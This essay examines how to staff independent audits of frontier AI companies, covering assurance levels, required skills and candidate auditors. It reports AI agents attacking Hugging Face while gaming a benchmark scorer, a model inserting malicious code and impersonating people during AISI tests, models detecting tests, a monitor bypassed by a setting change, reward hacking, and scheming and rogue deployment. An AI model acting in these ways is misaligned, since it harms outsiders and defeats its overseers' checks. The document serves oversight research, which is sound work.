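# Staffing independent audits and inspections of frontier AI companies

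## What outside auditors of AI companies do, and why they are now wanted

Frontier AI companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, train AI models at or near the limit of current capability. They write their own safety policies, run most of the tests on their own models and decide what to publish about the results. An outside auditor is a person or organisation independent of the company that checks its safety and security claims using information the public cannot see. Financial auditors do something similar with company accounts, and testing laboratories with consumer products. AI auditing is a young occupation, and people still disagree about what it involves.

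*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest description so far, a proposal with several dozen contributors from universities, research institutes and evaluation groups. It defines frontier AI as general-purpose systems whose performance is no more than a year behind the best available, so the list of companies that an auditor might have to visit changes as the technology advances.

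### Evaluation, audit and inspection

Even specialists don't agree on the vocabulary. Elliot Jones, a researcher who had interviewed AI developers and independent assessors, told Lawfare that some of them defined "evaluation" and "audit" identically, while others treated one as part of the other. The differences matter for staffing because the three main kinds of outside check need different people with different powers. An *evaluation* is a test or study of what a model can do or tends to do. An *audit* is an outside check of a company's safety claims and practices against a standard, using non-public information. An *inspection* is a check by people with a legal or treaty right of entry, which the inspected party cannot withdraw at will.

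Suppose a company's published safety policy promises not to release any model capable of serious cyberattacks until certain safeguards work. An evaluator gives the finished model a set of hacking tasks and counts how many it completes. This measures what the model can do, and the evaluator can often do it remotely. An auditor checks whether the company kept its promise. This includes finding out whether staff tested the version that customers later received, whether the results arrived before the release decision, and whether whoever made that decision read them. The auditor needs test logs, internal messages and interviews, as well as a standard to judge the company against, which in this case is the policy. An inspector may ask the same questions, but a statute or treaty gives the inspector the right to enter, and the company cannot cancel the visit to avoid difficult questions.

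An evaluation thus differs from an audit mainly in what it examines, while an audit differs from an inspection in who has the power to start and end it. But Brundage and colleagues use "evaluation" more broadly, to cover studies of the organisation that runs a model, and any serious audit will include some model testing.

Evaluations are easily mistaken for audits, as METR's early work shows. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that began as a team within the Alignment Research Center, a research organisation. There it tested OpenAI's GPT-4 before the model's release in 2023 and ran similar tests on Anthropic's Claude. Some people took it for an official auditor, but METR rejected the label in an early statement: "We should not be considered to have 'audited' GPT-4 or Claude." It had worked under a non-disclosure agreement, with neither the right nor the duty to report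 its findings outside the companies, and there was no formal expectation that those findings would inform the decision to release. Its access was also too limited for a proper evaluation, let alone an audit. According to OpenAI, the testers could not fine-tune GPT-4 (train it further for particular tasks) and never had the final version released to the public.

METR now describes its work as measurement research, evaluations, incident investigations and other published assessments, all aimed at finding out whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI agents. An agent is an AI system that carries out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. METR's *Updates* for September and October 2026 include entries on a pre-release test of Claude Opus 5.5, written testimony to the US Senate, a review of part of an Anthropic risk report, and three weeks in which one METR employee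 and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, looked for weaknesses in OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents.

METR does much of an auditor's job when it checks a company's written risk claims against private evidence, but companies still take part by choice. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and answered questions about how they used and monitored them. Unlike in earlier arrangements, none of the companies had a right to approve the published report. Each could still redact its own non-public information, and could leave the pilot silently before approving the release of any such information. METR wrote that it had not designed the pilot "to provide robust accountability", and that its need for good working relationships with the companies had influenced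 which redactions it resisted.

### Why a company's own report does not settle the matter

Frontier AI companies already publish safety policies, risk reports and "system cards", which accompany a new model and describe its tested abilities and risks. Even careful readers of these documents may still need an auditor.

But most of the decisive evidence stays private, often for good reasons. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that some information relevant to its safety work would help malicious actors, and some, such as details of training and computing power, is commercially sensitive. Brundage and colleagues expect the private share to grow. A company may use its most dangerous systems only internally, where no customer or academic can test them, and a description of a safeguard detailed enough to convince an expert may also help someone break it.

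Even if AI companies disclosed everything, most readers would lack the expertise to interpret the evidence. A low score on a test of dangerous abilities can mean that the model lacks the ability, that the testers prompted it badly, or that the model performed below its real level because it detected the test. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko describes an experiment by Transluce, a nonprofit AI laboratory, in which researchers kept the tasks the same and varied only the user's identity. Models gave more cautious answers to people who appeared to work at AI companies, a difference that nobody could detect from a published score. The effects were small on average. Older models had sometimes revealed in their written reasoning that they recognised the person they were dealing with, but Transluce's Jacob Steinhardt says this sign is no longer visible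 in newer ones.

The company that judges whether a model is too risky to release also profits from releasing it. Brundage and colleagues describe how this puts pressure on internal safety teams to narrow their tests or sign off early. This can happen without bad faith. They also point to groupthink, the habit in close-knit teams of suppressing doubts and explaining away warnings. Outsiders offer some protection against it. As evidence that outsiders find problems, they cite tests by two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, that led developers to fix safety flaws before release.

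An outside auditor can see much of the same private material as a company and still disagree with some of its conclusions. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) is based on a private version of Anthropic's August report and a large amount of other non-public data. METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models in question was low, but differed on the company's early-warning threshold, which METR thought the models had plausibly already crossed. Someone who read only Anthropic's report would have seen only the company's side of that disagreement.

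This remedy is limited, however, when the public can't see the auditor's main evidence. In the companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. The public then has to trust METR's judgement instead of Anthropic's. That is an improvement if METR is competent and impartial, but outsiders have few ways to check.

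Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that companies' claims about loss of control are "far too high-level and imprecise" for anyone to verify or disprove, and that no settled method exists for measuring whether a powerful system would try to undermine human control. Cotra therefore thinks outsiders should act less like auditors checking claims and more like scientists. They should form hypotheses about risk, find ways to test them inside the companies and publish as much of the underlying evidence as they can. Publication would let rival companies learn from each other's methods and bring in scientists who do not stand to profit from moving quickly. It would also let other experts see which evaluators do good work, making it harder for a company to get away with hiring a friendly one.

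The objection is strong when the question is whether a system might escape human control, but much weaker for plainer questions, such as whether a company ran the tests its policy required, on the right model, before the release date. An auditor who can see the records and interview staff can answer those today. Frontier AI companies raise both kinds of question, and each kind needs different people to answer it.

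### The Hugging Face incident and the demand for outsiders

Interest in audits was already growing in the first half of 2026. California's Senate had passed SB 813, a bill on AI safety standards, by 31 votes to 7. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for the July 1 hearing, *SB 813* (2026), opened with a quotation praising audits. An event later that month made the subject urgent.

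In July, OpenAI was running large numbers of agents through a benchmark of hacking exercises. It had intended to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and roughly 700 then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code for other developers. The attack seems to have grown out of the agents' attempts to learn how the benchmark's automatic scorer worked so that they could pass the exercises, some of which were impossible to solve as set.

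These figures come from outsiders. On July 28, days after OpenAI disclosed the breach, METR proposed that companies log such incidents systematically and open the most serious to deeper investigation. The Decoder, covering the proposal, noted that METR had already documented dozens of other cases across the major developers. On July 29, METR and OpenAI agreed on terms for an investigation of the breach. METR published its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) on August 26. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) contrasted that count with the one or two agents people had previously supposed were involved.

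The investigation is the best-known example of outsiders examining a serious failure at a frontier AI company. Two people from METR and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. The original plan was for two days, but OpenAI invited them back after they raised questions about the data and pointed out gaps in it. For the first two visits they had about 285 transcripts of agents' activity. By the end they had about 1,300, along with more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000.

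OpenAI also set much of the investigation's scope. It chose the range of dates and could redact any non-public information beyond the general scope and terms of the engagement. The two sides agreed on seven questions, one of them added at OpenAI's request. The questions did not cover whether OpenAI's safeguards had been effective, how far the security breach extended, how the behaviour had arisen in training, or how good the company's own investigation and planned repairs were. The investigators could not query the internal model chiefly responsible, which OpenAI had closed off after the incident. Their evidence that the transcripts were unredacted was OpenAI's word and the fact that they had noticed nothing missing. Brundage and colleagues grade audits on four AI Assurance Levels, according to how much confidence the audits support. They reserve the top level for audits that can rule out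 serious deception by the company, and they do not think that level is feasible yet.

The investigation was also short of staff. Three people could not read over a thousand transcripts in six days, as many were millions of words or word-fragments long. They gave most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had itself taken part in the incident. METR reported that these agents made errors that went unnoticed for some time and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. It could not rule out that the reading agents had lied. It also said that an investigation on this scale would have been completely infeasible in the time without them. More investigators or more time would have allowed more checking by hand.

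OpenAI published its own account the same day. METR had not seen that account beforehand and did not set out to confirm it, and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, pointed to matters that OpenAI still had not disclosed. Two weeks later Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) sent OpenAI a list of questions, including whether the company had restricted information for METR and Redwood's "independent audit". This repeated, for an incident investigation, the earlier confusion about METR's role in model tests. The investigation was not an independent audit in the sense given earlier, because the investigators did not hold OpenAI to any standard and their brief did not cover the adequacy of its safety practices.

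It was also not an inspection. Two experts quoted by Common Dreams, Arnold and Llerena, said that, as far as they knew, everyone who examined the incident had done so "at OpenAI's discretion and with its consent". They wanted a federal body with technical staff and the authority to compel documents and testimony, which could bring in groups like METR as partners. METR's remarks partly support their case. METR acknowledged that the risk of discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future had affected some judgement calls in its drafting, although it stood by its conclusions. An investigator with a right of entry would have less reason to consider that risk.

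Support for outside audits then came from legislators, governments and the AI companies themselves. Within days of OpenAI's disclosure, six members of the US House of Representatives, from both parties, proposed mandatory security audits of the most powerful models by auditors accredited by the Department of Commerce, according to a news report posted by Representative Lieu's office. Until then, evaluators had worked with the companies on a "limited, precarious and often remote basis", according to *Will the AI labs let inspectors in?* (Ough, 2026). In September the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI voiced support for placing evaluators inside frontier AI companies, and by mid-October Anthropic and other companies had signed a White House accord that included a pledge to work with external auditors or evaluators. CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*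 (2026) reported that California and dozens of countries also wanted mandatory audits.

All these plans assume a supply of auditors. An investigation by three people, who relied on the company's goodwill and on an AI model that was itself involved, is a limited basis for a system meant to cover every frontier AI company year-round. Building such a system first requires knowing who could do the work, how many such people there are, and who should be in charge of them.

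## The skills and teams an audit needs

An audit of a frontier AI company draws on several professions that seldom work in the same organisation. Brundage and colleagues consider expertise in AI evaluation, safety, security and governance the minimum, with further specialists for subjects such as biological weapons. If an organisation lacks some of these skills, they propose that it hire subcontractors under a lead auditor who takes responsibility for the whole audit. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an audit team must have a counterpart for every role on the development team, because otherwise some roles escape the audit. A narrow audit requires fewer kinds of expertise. Checking that a company ran its promised tests before a release does not require an expert in computer chips, but auditing the whole company might.

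### The tasks and the people they require

Agreeing the scope of an audit takes both legal and technical expertise. Lawyers negotiate the contract, which settles what the auditors may see, how they must protect it and what they may publish. But a technical mistake at this stage can undermine the rest of the audit. Brundage and colleagues describe audits that reach a true finding about one system but leave a false impression of the company. The auditors might examine the best-known product while a riskier model with wider permissions runs inside the company, or test a model shortly before the company relaxes a filter or connects a new tool. Someone on the team has to know enough about how AI companies build and run their systems to ask for things the company did not offer.

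Model testing needs machine-learning engineers who can draw out a model's full abilities, and subject specialists who can tell whether its answers are dangerous. Some tests also need expensive materials. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), an evaluator named Canal says his team would have to buy information about serious, unpublished software flaws to test models on them responsibly. Information about a single flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and the Russian and North Korean governments bid up the prices. One frontier AI company dismissed the concern and told Canal that its model could look for new flaws on the open internet.

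Auditors need engineers who have worked on similar systems to review training and monitoring records. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) argue in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that evaluators need access to a company's infrastructure and staff as well as its documents. They cite METR's test of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own agents. METR found that changing one setting caused the system to misclassify agents' activity, which made that activity much less likely to be monitored. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure.

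Chiodo told Krywko that a million documents are as useless to an auditor as none, and that "these auditors need access to people, primarily". An interviewer needs enough technical knowledge to notice an evasive answer, and enough experience of organisations to work out who made a decision and under what pressure. Brundage and colleagues point out that understanding the incentives of the people who wrote a document also helps an auditor judge how far to trust it.

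For security, auditors can turn to penetration testers, whom companies in many industries already hire to try to break into their systems. AI companies also face some threats that are unfamiliar to these testers, such as someone tampering with the data a model learns from. A company can also protect its public product well but poorly guard its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who stole the weights could run the model without the product's safeguards. If a separate firm checks conventional security, Brundage and colleagues want the lead auditor to see its findings, so that there are no gaps between the two reviews.

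An audit needs research scientists to judge the company's risk argument, which the company may present as a "safety case", a structured set of claims and evidence that a system is safe. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, has suggested what such an argument should cover. Its *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) proposes four claims that a developer should be able to support before it continues development: that training did not reward the model for subverting its developers, that strong tests suggest it has no tendency to do so, that it never tried to while in use inside the company, and that someone would detect the reasoning behind any such attempt. Test results and logs provide direct evidence for most of these claims, but auditors need scientific judgement to assess whether monitors would catch reasoning that nobody has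 yet seen.

The audit report has to state what the auditors examined, how confident they are, what they concluded and why, and what the company should fix. Brundage and colleagues also want it to include enough detail for another auditor with the same access to repeat the key steps. The lead auditor must correct factual errors that the company points out without giving in to the company on the conclusions, and needs legal advice on confidential material. Brundage and colleagues note that requiring lead auditors to sign their findings has improved results in financial auditing.

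### The four AI Assurance Levels

How many people an audit needs, and for how long, depends on how much confidence it has to provide. The AI Assurance Levels that Brundage and colleagues proposed in January 2026 run from a short study of one system to permanent checks on a company that might be trying to deceive its auditors.

| Level | Duration | What the auditors see | What the findings support | Who does the work |
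|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited assurance | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, tested remotely, and a little internal information about it | The system has no glaring problems, if the company's statements are true | One evaluation organisation or a small team |
| AAL-2, moderate assurance | Months at least | Some of the models' internal workings, samples of training and test logs, decision records, and staff in several departments | The company follows its stated practices in the areas sampled, though sophisticated fraud could go unnoticed | One or more accredited organisations, with a lead auditor and specialist subcontractors |
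| AAL-3, high assurance | Several years | All models and training data, and any process, decision or relevant employee | The conclusion is very likely true, and most concealment would come to light | Several accredited auditors, many subcontractors, and an oversight body that can inspect the audit |
| AAL-4, very high assurance | Continuous | All of this, plus tamper-evident records, computing hardware and unannounced site visits | The company is not deceiving the auditors in any way that matters | Several independently chosen teams, probably with government involvement and security clearances |

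A group of model testers can do most of an AAL-1 audit, because the work is mainly running their own tests, reading the documents they receive and interviewing a few key people. At AAL-2, the auditors also repeat a sample of the company's internal tests, check that the model they examined is the one customers use, and question staff in safety, security, policy and product teams. This takes months and requires most of the professions described above. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announces a pilot with six people at OpenAI for four months, which would fall in the AAL-2 range by length alone.

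An AAL-3 audit occupies its auditors for years. They review major training runs and release decisions as they happen, so they cannot fit the work between other assignments. AAL-4 also requires specialists in hardware and cryptography, and its teams must be independent of one another, so auditing a single company could require several experts in each of these rare specialties.

Brundage and colleagues estimated, with very high uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit costs roughly $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the two highest levels several million dollars a year. They thought every frontier AI company should have at least AAL-1, and those closest to the state of the art should aim for AAL-2 soon. They also thought AAL-3 might become possible in early 2027 if significant investment began quickly.

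### Why testing only the final model comes too late

Until recently, outside evaluators often received a model shortly before its public release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (September 2026) argues that such tests could not have caught problems like the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. A company may use a model internally long before releasing it, and the model could try to escape control during that time. Apollo's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, told Axios that "external deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm". Much of the risk also depends on the procedures around the model, such as whether the company's monitors cover every use of it, and a test of the model alone won't reveal flaws in those procedures.

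The third limitation Apollo describes is that models can often recognise a test. For its September assessment of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Apollo had a near-final version for three days, much less than the few weeks of a typical AAL-1 audit. The model falsified data labels in 0.17% of runs, compared with 36% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, but in 41–51% of samples its output also mentioned that it might be in a test. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way, given these mentions and the short testing window.

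Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (July 2026) had made a more detailed case for earlier access. It concerns "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues goals its developers did not intend. A scheming model can pass tests of its final version if it judges well when to act on those goals and testers can't interpret its reasoning. The tendency might have been easier to see halfway through training, before further training hid it. Apollo is very uncertain about this, and accepts that scheming could also emerge without detectable signs at any stage. It also intends to carry out such assessments, so it has an interest in the conclusion. But the case for earlier access doesn't depend on scheming models. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were running inside OpenAI, and a check on the final model would have come too late to catch them.

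Auditors would need more skills if they had access earlier in a model's development. Testing intermediate versions is the easiest step, since it takes much the same skills as testing finished models. Inspecting training data requires people who understand reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for what it produces. They have to distinguish a single faulty dataset, which the company can remove, from a pressure towards bad behaviour across hundreds of training tasks. For that, they would need to know how the company designs its rewards and filters out failed attempts, and these methods are among its most valuable secrets.

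Apollo also proposes that outsiders review the decisions a company makes during training. For example, staff might notice alarming statements in a model's written reasoning and add training examples with more acceptable reasoning. Doing this once may be sensible, but doing it repeatedly may teach the model to write reassuring reasoning regardless of what it then does. A reviewer would read the company's record of what staff saw and how they responded. Nobody yet knows how much such correction is acceptable, so the reviewer has no standard to apply and needs a researcher's judgement. Apollo thinks these kinds of assessment may need separate organisations.

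Outsiders would probably struggle to learn how to do this, because companies have little reason to open their training runs to people without a proven method, and outsiders can't develop a method without seeing training runs. Apollo suggests starting with older runs, or with the small slice of data between two versions that behave differently. It concedes that a developer will always know its own training better than outsiders can. Outsiders can offer specialised knowledge of scheming, but this works only if several developers take part and share the cost of building it. Assessments that run alongside training need not delay a release, but they would require staff continuously rather than for a few days of hurried testing.

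### Running dangerous tests safely

Auditors also need to know how to run tests safely, because a badly run test can harm people. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that agents in one of its routine cybersecurity evaluations had acted against real people and organisations.

The agents had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI ran the task 122 times with seven models. It gave the agents internet access, partly so that they could download tools, and, to measure the models' full abilities, switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. Both choices were common in frontier AI evaluations but don't reflect how the public uses these models.

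According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) adds that nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs were affected. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and used false identities to press the project's maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but wrote that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that avoiding it had depended on human vigilance.

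The agents behaved badly, but AISI also acknowledged its own mistakes. In a number of runs, an error in the instructions led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task by permitted means, but agents also overstepped in some runs where they had what they needed. AISI had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because earlier models had not seemed to need that instruction. It had once judged open internet access an acceptable risk and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. No one was watching the runs live. The first warning came when general security monitoring detected unusual data leaving a test machine, up to three days after the agents' unsanctioned activity began.

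AISI was able to stop every run and isolate the machines within an hour of the alert because it had its own security team. A smaller evaluation group may not have one, and would need at least network engineers to contain its tests, people or software to watch them live, and someone to check beforehand that each task has a permitted solution. AISI has since worked on similar measures, and said in August that it intended to have METR review the incident. The incident also gives some support to Canal's reluctance to let a model look for software flaws on the open internet.

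Evaluators outside government have had similar trouble. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. All four happened in tests built by the same evaluation partner. Claude's instructions described the test as a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected Claude to the internet.

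Engineers can contain a test, but explaining what a model did in it takes alignment researchers, who study whether models act as their developers intend. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the July test in simulation for AISI. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other companies. They advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning describes the situation as simulated. An inexperienced auditor might well have accepted the model's explanation and dismissed the finding.

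### How much of the work AI can do

If people with these skills are scarce, AI tools might make up for some of the shortage. These tools already do much of the reading. AISI reviewed its runs with automated scanning and expert analysis, and the Hugging Face investigators relied on AI agents that Charnock and colleagues describe as "often-unreliable".

Anthropic's search for incidents like those four shows the value of such tools and a weakness. Its first search, by AI agents, covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed a set in which the models had also had internet access. In August, Anthropic found that set only because people were gathering transcripts that METR had requested, and the set contained the fourth incident. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The review found the same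 four incidents and no others as serious. No audit team could do that review by hand, since one person spending a minute on each transcript would need more than 75 working years.

Testing could also be automated. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to automate their procedures wherever feasible, so that they can apply the same methods at every company and keep monitoring systems as they change. For example, an AI agent could repeat a company's internal tests or look for ways past a safeguard, and a person could check the results fairly quickly. Automation might also make audits cheaper over time, although Brundage and colleagues think auditors may need to spend more on computing power as the stakes rise, which could cancel out the saving.

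Judging a risk argument is harder to hand over to an AI tool, because a person cannot check the tool's answer without redoing much of the work. Scientists also have no agreed standard for judging some things, such as the corrections a company makes during training, so an AI tool has none to apply. In the follow-up to AISI's July test, Järviniemi and colleagues found that models from several companies gave invalid reasons for their actions. A model reviewing a record of those actions might find the same reasons convincing.

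AI will probably save auditors more time on testing and reading than on deciding what to examine or judging whether the company's argument holds. Anthropic made a mistake in deciding what to examine in its first search, which missed transcripts because it never covered them.

Auditors who use AI tools must also choose whose to use. In Anthropic's search, Claude reviewed transcripts of Claude, and an outside auditor who did the same would be relying on the system under examination. A model from a rival company would avoid that conflict, but the audited company may refuse to let a rival's system read its most sensitive records. An openly available model run on the auditor's own computers would better protect those records. It would probably be less capable, though, and the auditor would need engineers to run it and people to check its work.

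## The groups auditors could be drawn from

No existing type of organisation employs everyone an audit needs, so the candidates differ mainly in which part of the work they can already do. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) compares six kinds of firm that might check whether a frontier AI company follows its own safety policy. It rates each on its knowledge of AI, risk management, experience of compliance reviews, public reputation and ability to protect sensitive information. The lead author works at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research institute.

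None rated high on all five. Evaluation groups such as METR and Apollo Research rated high on AI and low on compliance reviews, while the largest accounting firms rated low on AI and high on compliance reviews. At least one author worked at METR, and the ratings date from May 2025, before METR began reviewing Anthropic's risk reports. The ratings also leave out universities, government institutes, former employees and rival companies.

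### Research groups that test models

METR's review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report is good evidence of what these groups can do. Anthropic had argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and its weaker models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. Its argument relied partly on an internal survey about use of the model. METR (2026) objected to the survey's small sample, framing and coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. Anthropic also overlooked the possibility that AI might greatly speed up AI research well before it could do all of that research. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

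An accountant might well have caught the miscounted answer, but anyone who doesn't study how AI research is changing would probably have missed the gap in the argument. METR also published two reviews, one of the original report and one of the changes it expected Anthropic to make. It recommended that readers use the first, which preserved a record of the original report's weaknesses.

METR can also compare companies, which a company's own staff can't easily do. It has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. After studying internal models at four of them, it concluded that agents used inside these companies plausibly had both the means and a reason to launch a small "rogue deployment", in which agents operate on their own without any human knowing (METR, *Progress Report*, 2026).

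An organisation that knows the secrets of several competitors is also an attractive target for thieves. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents that year. In March, attackers stole a credential for public models and ran up a large bill in credits. In May, attackers probed METR's systems and tried but failed to reach internal data through a connection it had accidentally left exposed. METR believes that no sensitive information got out, but it treated both incidents as near misses and increased its spending on security. Homewood and colleagues had rated evaluation groups only medium for protecting sensitive information.

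METR is a nonprofit and says it takes no funding from frontier AI companies, although they give it free use of their models. Apollo Research became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a public mission written into its legal purposes, in January 2026, though it is often grouped with the nonprofits. Apollo Research (2026) said it made the change because it expected demand for its work to outgrow what a nonprofit could supply. It raised money from investors and set up a separate team to sell software for monitoring AI agents, at first to companies at the frontier of developing or using them. Its potential customers therefore include companies whose models it assesses. To protect its mission, Apollo has reserved some board seats for directors who are independent of the company and its funders.

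Apollo Research's best-known work examines how models behave during and after training. In research with OpenAI, Apollo found that as reinforcement learning progressed, models could increasingly favour what a grader would reward over what users or OpenAI's leadership had asked for. Few outsiders have shown they can do this kind of study. But OpenAI was a partner in the research, so it is weak evidence of how Apollo would manage with a company that disliked its questions.

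Transluce, the nonprofit behind the experiment on how models treat AI company staff, specialises in checking whether tests measure what they are supposed to. In a six-week pilot at OpenAI, planned to start in early December, it will examine how well the company's own alignment tests capture deception, manipulation and "reward hacking", in which a model games the scoring of a task instead of doing it. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, has subject knowledge that general model testers lack. In October, Anthropic named it as one of its evaluators.

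Some research groups are closer to suppliers than to auditors. Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, is one of the four assessors OpenAI announced in November. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers to use in making improvements. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the extra help but thought the arrangement looked much like contract work. Goodfire may be very good at finding faults in a model, but helping a client fix its product is a different job from telling the public whether the client kept its promises.

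### Accounting, consulting and security firms

Professional auditors are used to turning a general promise into a list of things to check. This is difficult with AI safety policies. In its first one, OpenAI described its risk thresholds as "speculative", according to Homewood and colleagues. An auditor of such a policy has to establish what the company meant by each commitment and which records would prove that it complied. If that is impossible, the auditor has to report that compliance can't be determined.

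The four largest accounting firms, Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC, audited every company in the S&P 500 index of large US firms in 2017, and they also check compliance with laws such as the EU's Digital Services Act. They have learned to protect secrets by working for banks and defence clients. But little of their work involves the training of frontier models, and Homewood and colleagues note that the quality of their audits may depend on experienced partners, whom this field may not yet have. The firms might also decide that a handful of AI companies is too small a market to justify the risk to their reputations.

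Deloitte has already done one small job of this kind, in an Anthropic trial that tested whether Claude could help people plan how to acquire a biological weapon. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) reports that groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan. One group had only basic internet resources, and another also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric covering the key steps. This shows that an accounting firm can apply set criteria to an unfamiliar and dangerous subject. It doesn't show whether Deloitte could judge if the rubric was right or if the participants got the most out of Claude, which are the questions where a model evaluator would be most useful.

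Consulting firms have similar experience of risk and secrecy but do fewer formal reviews. Accenture gained some of the AI expertise it lacked by acquiring Faculty, a British AI company with about 400 staff, in a deal agreed in January 2026. Faculty had worked closely with the UK government and, according to eWeek's *Accenture Expands AI Capabilities With Faculty Acquisition* (2026), with OpenAI and Anthropic on AI safety. It now leads Accenture's evaluation partnership with Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), the work will include attacking models to find weaknesses, assessing their alignment and testing their safeguards. The low rating that Homewood and colleagues gave consulting firms for AI knowledge may therefore be out of date for Accenture, though the partnership is too new to have proved it. Accenture is also a major customer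 of Anthropic. When the two companies expanded their commercial partnership, Anthropic said that tens of thousands of Accenture developers would use Claude Code, its programming tool, in the tool's largest deployment yet.

Other firms are keen to enter the market. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) quotes Eric Syphard, head of AI at the defence and technology contractor Booz Allen, who complains that existing evaluations take a "performance-only view of the world". Syphard says many don't measure how often a model creates software vulnerabilities or how much its answers vary from prompt to prompt. Booz Allen evaluates AI systems for clients, so it would gain if buyers agreed. The complaint is fair for benchmarks that developers use to advertise their models, but much less so for the work of groups like METR and Apollo, which mostly study whether models misbehave and whether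 anyone would notice. Syphard's examples suggest that Booz Allen knows how software fails in use, which would help with part of an audit.

Schellman, a cybersecurity assessment firm, has a similar interest, since it sells accredited AI assurance. Its chief executive, Desai, argues in *Schellman CEO* (2026) that technical evaluators understand model behaviour and methods of attack, while assurance professionals know how to examine governance, internal controls and evidence. Desai considers both necessary and says neither background automatically qualifies someone to assess every aspect of an AI system. The argument is more persuasive than a sales pitch because it also applies to Schellman's own profession. Desai also warns that customers may take a favourable report with a narrow scope as an endorsement of the whole system. Assurance firms have long experience of stating in their reports what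 they did not examine.

Specialist security firms such as NCC Group and Mandiant are better than most candidates at finding weaknesses and guarding what they learn, but they know less about how a company should govern AI risks. Mandiant also belongs to Google, so it can't be an independent auditor of Google, and its ownership might worry Google's rivals. Firms that call themselves AI auditors mostly check ordinary uses of AI, for example under New York City's law on biased hiring tools. Their usual clients don't need strong security, so few of these firms have it. Law firms are skilled at interviewing staff, and in many places legal privilege protects what they find. That protection might make a company more candid, but it could also help the company keep bad news private.

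### Government institutes and universities

Government institutes answer to ministers or agency heads instead of customers or donors. The UK AI Security Institute has the strongest public record of testing. Its July 2026 tests were demanding enough to reveal behaviour that developers needed to know about, but the institute also made errors in running them, which shows that government evaluators can make the same mistakes as private ones.

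The role of the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation depends on the administration in power. Curi reports that the White House prefers the industry to police itself, and quotes an official who said of the companies, "These people are not 12-year-olds." In the EU, the European AI Office oversees the rules for general-purpose models. The Office gets technical assistance from METR, which also partners with the UK institute and belongs to a US government consortium on AI safety. These government bodies and the research groups therefore draw partly on the same people, so counting them as separate sources of auditors would overestimate the supply.

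University scientists can offer deep knowledge of a single subject, and their salaries don't normally depend on an AI company's goodwill. But they have students to teach, and few have the secure facilities needed to audit unreleased models. Those whose careers depend on publishing may also be reluctant to spend months on work that a company can partly keep secret.

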